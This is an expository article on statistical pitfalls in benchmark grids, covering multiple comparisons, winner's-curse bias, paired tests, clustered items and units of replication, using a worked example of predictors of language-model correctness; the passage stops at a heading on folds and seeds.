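# Multiple comparisons and paired tests in benchmarks of many models and predictors

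## What a benchmark grid is and what its numbers estimate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples, called items, and a rule for scoring answers to them. Machine learning researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. Because many systems consist of interchangeable parts, researchers often build every combination of the parts, score each one on the same items and print the scores in one table, called a benchmark grid. Each combination, with its score, is a cell. Researchers usually rank the cells and print the top one in bold.

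Two topics in statistics bear on whether that ranking is meaningful. Multiple comparisons is the problem of drawing many conclusions from one body of data. Every test carries some chance of a false positive, and a large grid allows many tests. Paired tests account for the scores in all the cells coming from the same items, which tends to make them rise and fall together. Both topics are well established, but practice lags behind. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recalls refereeing five papers for a recent leading conference, only one of which compared its models satisfactorily.

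### A grid of 100 cells

Suppose a company uses four language models, M1 to M4, and wants to predict, before paying for an answer, whether a given model will get a given prompt right. It first converts the prompt into a list of numbers with an embedding, a program that gives similar texts similar lists. A classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples, then uses the numbers to predict "right" or "wrong". One embedding and one trained classifier together form a predictor.

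The company has five embeddings (E1 to E5) and five kinds of classifier (C1 to C5), which make 25 pairings. It also has a log of old prompts and knows which of the four models (M1 to M4) answered each one correctly. It uses this log to train one predictor for each pairing and model, which gives a grid of 100 cells. Then it tests every predictor on the same 1,000 new prompts. A cell's accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the predictor correctly guesses whether the model's answer is right. For example, the M1 predictor that combines E2 with C3 guesses correctly on 700 prompts, so its accuracy is 70%.

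(There are two accuracies here, and they are easy to mix up. M1 answers some share of the prompts correctly. The predictor is correct *about M1* on some other share. The cells hold the second number.)

The numbers are invented, but researchers have studied the task. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations, recorded after it had read a question but before it had written anything. The classifiers predicted the model's success on several kinds of knowledge question but did worse on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used a closely similar layout in *PredictaBoard*, crossing 41 language models with four embeddings and three classifiers to make 492 cells. The classifiers predicted from the prompt alone whether the language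 model would succeed, and most cells scored close to blind guessing.

### What 70% on 1,000 prompts estimates

The predictor was right on 700 of these 1,000 prompts, and there is no uncertainty in that count. But the company cares about the next hundred thousand prompts, which won't be exactly the same as these. For that purpose, 70% is an estimate of the predictor's accuracy over the whole population of similar prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider set of similar ones.

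The standard error measures how far the estimate typically strays from the population value. If the company drew a fresh 1,000 prompts again and again, the predictor's accuracy would come out slightly different each time, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those results. For items scored right or wrong it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. At 70% on 1,000 items this gives √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.45 percentage points. Precision is expensive: 4,000 prompts would only halve it. The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws. If the 1,000 prompts were really 100 documents with ten questions about each, the true standard error would probably be larger, since a predictor that misjudges one question about a document is likely to misjudge the others.

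A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 67.2% to 72.8%. If we drew many new samples and built an interval this way from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population accuracy.

Suppose the company's log is long enough to establish that M1 answers 67% of such prompts correctly. A predictor that always predicts "right" is then correct 67% of the time. The null hypothesis is that the E2 and C3 predictor's population accuracy is also 67%, and that it scored three points higher only because of which prompts happened to be sampled. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as far from it as the one observed. Here, a score three or more points from 67% in either direction would occur in about 4.4% of samples, so p is about 0.044. The probability that the predictor is no better than always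 predicting "right" is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that a predictor of this kind would work and on how many others the company tried.

The significance level is the p-value, chosen in advance and usually 5%, below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. At that level the company concludes that the predictor beats the constant guess. A useless predictor would appear to differ from 67% about one time in twenty, which is a tolerable risk when testing one predictor but much less so when testing a hundred.

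A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the predictor's population accuracy is 70%, a true advantage of three points, the company's test reaches significance in only about 52% of samples. Raising the power to the customary 80% would take either an advantage of a little over four points or around 1,900 prompts. A non-significant result from 1,000 prompts is therefore weak evidence that two accuracies are equal.

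Miller similarly calculates that detecting a three-point gap between two language models with 80% power takes 969 questions. This assumes that each question's score is a probability, which is much less noisy than a single right-or-wrong mark, and that the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. Grids of right-or-wrong items can easily need several times as many questions.

### Which cells can be compared

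The 25 predictors for M1 were all scored on the same 1,000 prompts with the same labels (whether M1 answered each prompt correctly). Any two of them can therefore be compared directly, and the right test is a paired one on their prompt-by-prompt differences. The 25 predictors for M2 also share prompts and labels with each other.

M1 and M2 have the same prompts but different labels, because the two models fail on different prompts. The public data behind several studies of this kind have this shape. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) describes *EmbedLLM* as a table of right-or-wrong marks with 112 rows, one per language model, and 36,054 columns, one per question. Each row is a different set of labels for a predictor to learn.

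Raw accuracy misleads badly across rows. The next table compares a 70% cell for each of the four language models with the constant guess.

| Language model | Prompts it answers correctly | Accuracy of the best constant guess | A 70% cell, relative to that guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 67% | 67% | 3 points above |
| M2 | 58% | 58% | 12 points above |
| M3 | 45% | 55% | 15 points above |
| M4 | 82% | 82% | 12 points below |

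An accuracy of 70% is a good result for M3 but a poor one for M4. Sorting all 100 cells by accuracy would fill the top of the list with predictors for M4, mainly because M4 is usually right.

A better choice of metric removes some of the trouble. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for comparisons across language models. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt the model got right than to a randomly chosen prompt it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, whatever the mix of labels. They warn against comparing models by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A predictor that always forecasts a model's average accuracy gets a Brier score of 0.221 for M1, where the average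 is 67%, and 0.148 for M4, where it is 82%. It looks much more skilled on M4, even though it uses no information about individual prompts in either case.

Even with AUROC, a gap between M1 and M4 reflects both the quality of the predictors and how predictable the models are. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) used one language model's internal activations to predict the correctness of others. With activations from Qwen3.5-122B, the AUROC was 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.798 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method was the same in both cases, so it is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

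So it is best to treat each language model as a separate dataset, and the company's grid as a five-by-five experiment carried out on four datasets. The datasets aren't fully independent, since a garbled prompt will probably cause errors in all four models. A recipe such as "E2 with C3" carries over from one dataset to the next, but it names four different trained predictors, one per language model. Williams similarly distinguishes predictors, which are finished functions from inputs to guesses, from learning algorithms, which produce a new predictor from each new training set. A single cell is evidence about one predictor, so claims about a recipe need several datasets, and this grid has only four.

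### Two published grids

Sunar, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *DARKIN*, built a grid from protein data. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and for most of the known attachment sites in human proteins nobody knows which kinase did the work. The task is to match a site, represented by the 15 amino acids around it, to the correct kinase, when none of the candidate kinases appeared in training. The researchers turned the sequences into numbers in 22 ways: 18 protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as other language models learn from text, and four simpler encodings. (Here the language model plays the part of the embedding.) They crossed these with two classifiers. One is a nearest-neighbour method that needs no training. The other is a bilinear model, which learns a matrix of weights linking sites to kinases. That makes 44 cells, of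 which these are ten:

| Representation | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear model |
|---|---|---|
| TAPE | 0.1200 | 0.1237 |
| ESM1v | 0.1121 | 0.1640 |
| ESM1B | 0.1119 | 0.1631 |
| Ankh-Large | 0.1106 | 0.0840 |
| One-hot encoding | 0.0897 | 0.0634 |

The scores are macro average precision. For each kinase, the predictor ranks all the test sites, and average precision is higher when the true sites are nearer the top. The macro average is the plain mean over kinases. A random ranking gets about 0.03. Sunar and colleagues preferred this metric to top-k accuracy, the share of sites with a true kinase among the k highest guesses, because small changes in the predictions for rare kinases caused large changes in accuracy. However, the simple formula for the standard error no longer applies with macro average precision.

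TAPE leads the left column and ESM1v the right. ESM1v's lead over ESM1B is 0.0009, but the standard deviation of ESM1v's score over three training runs was 0.0028, so retraining alone could plausibly reverse the order. That standard deviation reflects only variation between training runs, and using a different set of test kinases would add more.

The other familiar grid compares text embeddings, with tasks in place of classifiers. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) fixes the datasets, task types and metrics, so one model's score is directly comparable to another's (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). For classification tasks, the evaluator trains a logistic regression on each model's embeddings and records its accuracy, so only the embeddings differ between models (*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, 2026). These grids are large; *EmbeddingGemma* (2025),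 a report on one small embedding model, covers 162 tasks.

An MTEB column is like one of the company's language models in that only scores within the same column share items. The columns also use different metrics, which makes averaging them awkward. Classification tasks use accuracy, for example, while clustering tasks use a measure of how well the clusters match the true categories. Besides average scores, *EmbeddingGemma* reports each model's rank by Borda count, a voting method that gives a model points for its position in every column.

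### Three questions

A company that is about to install one predictor for M1 needs to know which cell is best, and it can make 300 pairwise comparisons among the 25 predictors to find out. It also needs a metric to define "best". Pacchiardi and colleagues measured the share of prompts that a user could accept while keeping the language model's errors below a chosen limit, and the order of the leading cells changed when they changed the limit.

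A manager deciding whether to install a predictor at all needs to know how good the best one is. The usual confidence interval around the top score does not show this, because it is meant for a predictor chosen before anyone saw the scores, and the company chose this one because its score was the highest.

If E2 is a paid service and E5 is free, the company also wants to know what E2 adds across all the classifiers and language models it might use, which it can't learn from a single cell. Published grids differ in whether one option is consistently best. Varshney and colleagues tried six sources of activations on 11 leading language models, and Qwen3.5-122B was the best source for all 11. Pacchiardi and colleagues found no embedding that consistently beat the others. In the *DARKIN* grid, the better embedding depends on the classifier. Moving from TAPE to ESM1v lowers the score by 0.008 with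 nearest neighbours and raises it by 0.040 with the bilinear model.

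## How chance differences turn into a ranking

The company's 25 predictors for M1 form 300 pairs to compare (25 × 24, divided by 2 because that product counts each pair twice). Across the four language models, there are 1,200 comparisons.

Suppose that all 25 predictors are equally accurate for each language model. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between any given pair. With 300 pairs per language model, the company should expect 15 false differences for each model and 60 in the whole grid, which could be mistaken for evidence about which embedding suits which classifier. Published grids leave similar room for error. *PredictaBoard* has 12 predictors for each of its 41 language models, which makes 66 comparisons per language model and 2,706 in all. If every true difference were zero, about 135 would come out significant.

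The company can reduce the number of false positives by making fewer comparisons. If it only wants to know whether any pairing beats the one it already uses, say E1 with C1, it needs 24 comparisons per language model, or 96 in all, and should expect about five false positives. But it has to choose that baseline before it sees the scores. Testing the gap between the top and bottom cells afterwards amounts to making all 300 comparisons and reporting the largest difference.

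### The chance of at least one false difference

A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false difference in the family. If the tests are independent and no true differences exist, the formula takes two steps. One test at significance level α avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. All m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is

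1 − (1 − α)^m

At α = 5%, the chance of at least one false difference is 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100, according to a textbook chapter called *Multiple Comparisons and Corrections*. The formula gives 71% for the company's 24 comparisons against a baseline. For 300 comparisons, the chance of no false difference is about one in five million.

The company's tests are not independent, however, because they all use the same baseline, E1 with C1. If the baseline happened to do badly on the sampled prompts, all 24 rivals look better by comparison. If it scored about as well as usual, few of them do. False differences therefore tend to occur together. With 25 equally good predictors and equally noisy scores, the chance of at least one false difference among the 24 tests is about 46%, compared with 71% if the tests were independent. The expected number is 1.2 either way, because averages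 add up whether or not the tests depend on each other.

This pattern also occurs in medical trials in which several treatments share one control group. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of how regulators treat such trials, notes that a common control lowers the probability of at least one false positive and raises the probability of two or more. The effect is slight with only two treatments. In a worked case in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, each of two treatments is compared with 234 control patients, 134 of whom are shared. The family-wise error rate is 4.77%, versus 4.94% for two separate trials.

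The 300 comparisons depend on each other even more strongly. If we know the gap between E1 with C1 and each of the other 24 predictors, we can work out all the remaining gaps by subtraction, so the comparisons contain only 24 separate pieces of information. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false difference only from near certainty to about 96%. Corrections for multiple comparisons lower it much further by requiring smaller p-values.

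The 25 scores also share the same prompts, so a prompt that has a wrong label or is unusually easy to judge affects most of them in the same direction, which helps the company.

### A ranking needs no test to mislead

Many benchmark papers run no statistical tests and simply sort the scores. Sorting also picks out lucky results, so it doesn't avoid the problem of false positives.

Suppose all 25 predictors for M1 have a population accuracy of 70%, and that each has its own independent luck with the prompts. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score falls at or below x. The top score falls at or below x only if all 25 do, which has probability F(x)^25. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this expression to prove that the best of several equally good, noisy scores exceeds a typical one on average whenever there is any noise at all. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected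 top of 25 is about 1.97 standard errors above the true value. (A handy approximation by the statistician Gunnar Blom puts the expected top of k scores at the point below which a fraction (k − 0.375)/(k + 0.25) of the bell curve lies.)

The standard error here is 1.45 points, so the top score is about 2.8 points too high on average. The company would typically see a table running from 72.8% down to 67.2%, with the winner about 0.6 points ahead of the runner-up, even though all 25 predictors are equally good. An ordinary test of the average gap between the top and bottom scores gives a p-value of about 0.005. If the company had tried 100 predictors for M1, the top score would be about 3.6 points too high.

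E2 with C3 scored 70% on M1, which gives a p-value of 0.044 when tested alone against the constant guess of 67%. But if all 25 predictors had a population accuracy of 67% and their scores varied independently, the best would score 69.9% on average, and there is about a 42% chance that at least one would reach 70%. The p-value of 0.044 still applies if the company named E2 with C3 in advance. If the company noticed it because it was at the top of the column, 70% is about what chance would produce.

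Economists and statisticians call this overstatement of the top score the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the goods.

### Shared luck cancels

Independent luck is the worst plausible case for the company, because only luck that the predictors don't share can change their order. Each score is the sum of the predictor's true accuracy, luck it shares with the other predictors because they saw the same prompts, and luck of its own. An easy batch of prompts raises all 25 scores together and leaves their order unchanged.

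Suppose any two predictors' scores have a correlation of 0.6. Then 60% of the variance is shared and 40% is specific to each predictor, so the part specific to each predictor has a standard deviation of √0.4 × 1.45, or about 0.92 points. Multiplying by 1.97 gives a bias of 1.8 points instead of 2.8. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, proved the general rule for normally distributed scores with equal true values: a correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ). Their application was studies that measure thousands of genes at once, but the algebra is the same.

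A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for classifiers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have been 62%. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. The correlations in the company's grid would surely vary, and two classifiers on the same embedding would probably agree more than two predictors with nothing in common.

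Shared items are therefore a large advantage. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured its size by simulating selections with repeated draws from real item-by-item scores. In one case they chose among eight configurations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 64 items in total from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration got eight items of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Across all their cases, separate items typically produced about five times as much excess as shared items. Some of the increase comes from each candidate having fewer items, and the rest from candidates no longer sharing the same luck.

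They also measured how much worse a wrong choice is, separately from how inflated the winning score is. On the 64 shared items, the chosen configuration was truly only 0.44 points worse than the best one available. A company that only wants a good predictor may therefore lose little by trusting the ranking, even when the winning score is a poor forecast of the winner's performance.

### More predictors and more items

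The average excess of the top score over the true accuracy grows slowly with the number of predictors and shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The next table gives this excess, in percentage points, for predictors that all have a true accuracy of 70%.

| Number of predictors | 1,000 items, independent luck | 1,000 items, correlation 0.6 | 4,000 items, independent luck |
|---|---|---|---|
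| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Most of the distortion from chance appears within the first 25 predictors. Going from 2 predictors to 25 adds two points in the first column, while going from 25 to 1,000 adds less than two more. The increase slows because a bell curve has thin tails, so even a thousand attempts seldom produce a score four standard errors too high.

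The leader among 25 equal and independent predictors has about 14 more correct answers after 250 prompts than its true accuracy would give on average, and about 28 more after 1,000 prompts. The surplus doubles when the number of prompts quadruples, so as a share of all prompts it halves, from 5.7 points to 2.8. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a general version, in which the first quarter of the data contributes about half of the final surplus as long as the candidates are equal. Once one candidate is clearly ahead, more data adds almost nothing to the surplus.

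These figures assume a normal distribution, which is a bad approximation when there are only a handful of items and accuracies are near 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues found that, with eight items per candidate and accuracies above 95%, it predicted an excess of nearly eight points when the actual excess was a little over two.

The effect is smaller on real leaderboards than in the independent column, but it is still visible. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems attempted 500 software engineering tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. It would have been nearly five points if the systems had been equally good and independent, but most were too weak to compete for the top score, and the strong ones tend to solve the same tasks. Even so, 0.9 points is large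 for that leaderboard, where seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller. The two largest excesses among the 14 benchmarks, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were both on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

### A thousand classifiers

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, start with a contest to predict the tosses of a fair coin. No entrant can be right more than half the time in the long run. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent entrants does so is 18%.

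Their main calculation is closer to a machine learning benchmark. They test 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90, on 3,000 items. The standard error of a single score is about 0.0055. The expected top score is 0.9173, and in 95% of such contests the top score stays below roughly 0.921. Treating 0.9173 as the state of the art would imply that the error rate had fallen from 10% to 8.3%, but every classifier's expected error rate on new data is still 10%.

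Now a better classifier arrives. Møllersen and Holsbø give it a true accuracy of about 0.911, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around 0.90, so that by the usual standard it would count as significantly better than any one of the 1,000. The probability that it scores at least 0.9173 on the same 3,000 items is 10%. Nine times out of ten, the only genuine improvement in the contest looks like a failure. (A field that publishes only new records would probably discard it.)

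Changing one input at a time reproduces the pattern in the company's table. The expected top score is 0.9135 with 100 classifiers instead of 1,000, and 0.9196 with 5,000. It is 0.9294 with 1,000 items instead of 3,000, and 0.9096 with 10,000. The top score exceeds the true accuracy by more as the true accuracy falls toward 50%, where right-or-wrong scores are noisiest.

Møllersen and Holsbø then relax the assumptions that the classifiers are independent and equally good. When the classifiers are not equally good, their true accuracies span a narrow range, and the best is 0.90.

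| Classifiers | Average top score | Standard deviation of the top score | Upper end of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent | 0.9173 | 0.0018 | 0.9213 |
| Unequal, independent | 0.9129 | 0.0021 | 0.9177 |
| Equal, dependent | 0.9140 | 0.0035 | 0.9207 |
| Unequal, dependent | 0.9101 | 0.0036 | 0.9173 |

Dependence between the classifiers reduces the winner's average excess from 1.7 points to 1.4 and doubles its spread. Luck shared by all the classifiers doesn't affect which one wins, but it still changes the winner's score, because an easy test set raises every score. The upper end of the interval barely changes, so a reader who sees one published record can't be much more confident that it is accurate. In the most realistic version, with unequal and dependent classifiers, the average excess is still one point.

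The reduction is probably larger in practice than in this table. Møllersen and Holsbø set the correlation between classifiers at 0.36, which they derive from the ImageNet agreement figures of Mania and colleagues. But their formula gives about 0.59 for an accuracy of 0.756 and an agreement of 0.85. With that correlation, the square-root rule would put the average top score of equal classifiers near 0.911.

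### When the danger is small

How much chance matters depends on what the ranking is used for. *AI Cartography* (2026) compared models' leaderboard ranks with their ranks on an estimate of general capability that filters out noise. The overall order was mostly preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Some of the reshuffling may occur because the estimate measures a slightly different quantity, but the results suggest that a leaderboard is more reliable for choosing a shortlist than for identifying the best model.

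With few candidates, the top score may be too high by only a negligible amount. When two equally good predictors have correlated scores, the top score is about half a point too high on 1,000 prompts. In *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) regard the bias as negligible when it is small compared with the standard error, as it usually is with a few candidates. The number of candidates has to include every predictor the company tried, even those left out of the table.

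Large true gaps also make a ranking more reliable, since a predictor that is far behind can't win by luck. Tan and colleagues show that when the true values form two well-separated clusters, only the members of the upper cluster affect the bias at the top. If five of the company's 25 predictors were truly ten points better than the rest, the expected excess would be the same as if only those five were compared, which is 1.7 points with independent luck. If one predictor were truly ten points better than all the others, the expected excess would be practically zero.

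Møllersen and Holsbø found a clear leader in a real competition to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. The competition had 3,752 teams and about 15,000 test images, and the top three accuracies were 0.9132, 0.9043 and 0.9028. The 95% confidence interval around the winner's accuracy runs from 0.9086 to 0.9177 and contains no other team's accuracy, so they consider luck an unlikely explanation for the lead. In another competition, on predicting obesity risk, the same kind of interval around the top score contained the scores of 921 of the 3,558 teams.

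Enough items can make up for almost any number of candidates. Mania and colleagues calculated that the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set are enough to measure 257,397 classifiers to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. The calculation doesn't rely on the classifiers being similar, but it does assume that nobody chose them by looking at earlier results on the same images. If the company could test its 25 predictors on 50,000 prompts and they were all equally good, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high, or 0.25 if the predictors' results had a correlation of 0.6.

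## Choosing what the results should generalise to

With 50,000 prompts, the company could be fairly sure which of its 25 predictors for M1 does best on prompts like those in its log. It would be much less sure whether the same pairing of embedding and classifier would still do best after retraining on a newer log, or when predicting the success of a fifth language model.

The unit of replication is whatever an analysis treats as one independent repeat, such as a prompt, a group of related prompts, a training run, a language model or a whole dataset. The choice of unit determines how many units there are and how much they differ from each other, which both go into the standard error. It also determines what the conclusion applies to.

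### Predictors, learning algorithms and tasks

Williams turns the distinction between predictors and learning algorithms into three questions, building on a 1998 taxonomy by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich.

When the question is whether one predictor beats another on one task, only the test items vary. This is the company's question if it plans to install the trained E2 and C3 predictor for M1 and leave it unchanged, and its 1,000 prompts are the sample.

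A researcher may want to know whether one learning algorithm beats another on one task. A company that retrains on each month's log, for example, regularly replaces its predictor, so it needs to know which algorithm tends to produce good ones. A lucky training set can make a poor algorithm look good, so the sample has to include several training sets, ideally independent ones. A grid with one trained predictor per cell has a sample of one. Williams observes that machine learning researchers consider the question of which algorithm is better much less often.

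When the question is whether one learning algorithm beats another across many tasks, the tasks are the sample. Williams gives an example with 11 language pairs, in which a graph neural network and a large language model each had to pick the natural sentence out of two that mix languages. On Turkish and English, only the language model was right 64 times and only the network was right 30 times. On Danish and English, only the network was right 198 times and only the language model was right 159 times. The network was ahead on four of the 11 pairs. A study of only Turkish and English would have given good evidence for the language model, but Williams's analysis of all 11 pairs gives a 21% probability that the language model would be meaningfully better on a new language pair, a 5% probability that the network would be, and a 74% probability that the two would be practically equivalent.

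### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study is about the particular values in it, and random if those values stand in for a larger set. In the company's grid, the embedding is normally fixed, because the company wants to know which of these five to use. The prompts are random, because these 1,000 matter only as a sample of a larger set.

The language model could be a fixed or a random factor. If the company only ever uses M1 to M4, the factor is fixed and the uncertainty comes from the prompts. If it wants to advise customers who use other models, the factor is random and the four models are a small sample. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners, makes the same distinction and recommends treating models as random when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about competent language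 models generally.

The company has to make this choice when it decides what to claim, because the data can't determine it. It should preferably do so before it sees any p-values, since treating a factor as fixed usually makes them smaller.

### One benchmark with three units

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) showed how much the unit matters on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The study used existing right-or-wrong marks for 15 language models, which had each answered every question under 100 different wordings of the prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini drew 100 questions at random from each subject so that each subject counted equally, which left 570,000 marks per model.

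For each pair of models they ran a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error, the standard deviation of the differences over √n. They then turned the test results into an interval of plausible ranks for each model. They did this three times, changing only the unit:

| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Models clearly separate, each with one possible rank |
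| Prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Much the same |
| Subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth from the top |

The mean difference between two models is the same in all three analyses, because each averages the same marks, but its standard error changes. Suppose one model leads another by one point, and exactly one of the two is right on a quarter of the answers. The differences between single answers then have a standard deviation of about 50 points. Dividing by √570,000 gives a standard error of 0.066 points, so the lead is 15 standard errors.

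The one-point lead can be much less certain if we average within subjects first. One model may be stronger in law and the other in physics, so that the 57 subject-level gaps have a standard deviation of six points. The standard error is then 6/√57, or 0.79 points, and the lead is only 1.3 standard errors (p is about 0.21). If we instead average within each of 100 prompt wordings, and the gap has a standard deviation of one point across wordings, the standard error is 0.1 and the lead again looks very strong, at ten standard errors.

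There were more wordings than subjects, which by itself would narrow the intervals. To check whether this mattered, Neuhof and Benjamini drew 57 wordings at random and repeated the analysis. The results were consistent, so the main reason for the overlap is that the models' relative strength varies by subject. In 27 of the 57 subjects, nearly all the models were statistically tied.

Treating single answers as independent is also a problem because a model's answers to one question under 100 wordings are hardly 100 separate pieces of evidence about its knowledge. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that the answer-level test supports claims only about this evaluation set. The subject-level test supports claims about new subjects, provided that the 57 resemble a sample from a wider population. That is questionable because MMLU's creators picked the subjects. A reader who cares only about these 57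 subjects could reasonably treat them as fixed and use the 5,700 questions as units, averaging each question's results over its wordings.

A difference between models also doesn't become important because its standard error is smaller. When Neuhof and Benjamini tested whether one model led another by more than two points, the rank intervals overlapped whichever unit they used.

### Items that come in groups

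The company's prompts may come in groups too. If its engineers made the 1,000 prompts by filling in 50 templates 20 ways each, errors will tend to cluster by template, as they would with several questions about one document.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the items in a group are. It is the share of the total variance in scores that lies between groups: 0 if the group makes no difference, 1 if every item in a group gets the same result. With m items per group, the variance of the average exceeds the simple formula's value by a factor called the design effect, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

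1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Each item contributes its own variance plus its covariance with each of the m − 1 other items in its group. This multiplies the variance of the mean by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items. With 20 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 513 independent ones.

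| ICC | Design effect | Effective prompts out of 1,000 | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 4.80 | 208 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 10.50 | 95 | 4.7 points |
| 1 | 20.00 | 50 | 6.5 points |

Even the small ICC of 0.05 changes a conclusion. With a design effect of 1.95, the p-value for E2 and C3 against the constant guess rises from 0.044 to about 0.15. (When comparing two predictors, the ICC that matters is that of their item-by-item differences. It may be lower, since a template that is equally hard for both predictors doesn't affect the difference.)

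The degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information lies behind the estimate of the spread, need adjusting as well as the effective number of items. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated classifiers that score several texts by each person and found that formula-based intervals were accurate only after both adjustments. With 50 templates there are 49 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval only from 1.96 to 2.01, but with five templates it would be 2.78.

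Real benchmarks can be much more clustered than the company's. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its ICC averages 0.896 across 30 models, so the design effect is about 40 and some 5,000 questions give as much information as 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the confidence interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, far too wide to separate the three leading models, which score within one point of each other. Clustering also matters on popular leaderboards. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that allowing for clustering by subject raised the number of unresolved gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten from four to six out of nine.

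Adding more questions from the same few groups doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, and that the standard corrections for clustering give intervals that are too narrow with so few sources. If a benchmark has a single source for some category of problem, no analysis of its data can show how much the result would change with another source.

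An analyst who doesn't want to estimate an ICC can average within groups and treat each average as one observation. Williams did this with 20,343 seconds of video, labelled by whether a particular mouse was visible. The seconds came from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, and consecutive seconds are nearly identical, so Williams analysed the 176 averages. Williams calls this conservative, because estimating the correlation between seconds might have recovered some of the lost information.

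Repeated ratings of the same answer by one language model also form a group, because a model that grades an answer incorrectly once usually repeats the error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item on the VerifyBench benchmark gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Whether the groups matter depends on whether the results must apply to new groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the classifier will have to work on new people, the sample size is 30. The researcher must also keep all of one person's segments on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier can score well by recognising people from the training data. Similarly, if the company's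 prompts next year will come from new templates, the template is the unit. If they will come from the same 50, the templates are fixed, so the differences between them no longer add uncertainty.

### Folds and seeds

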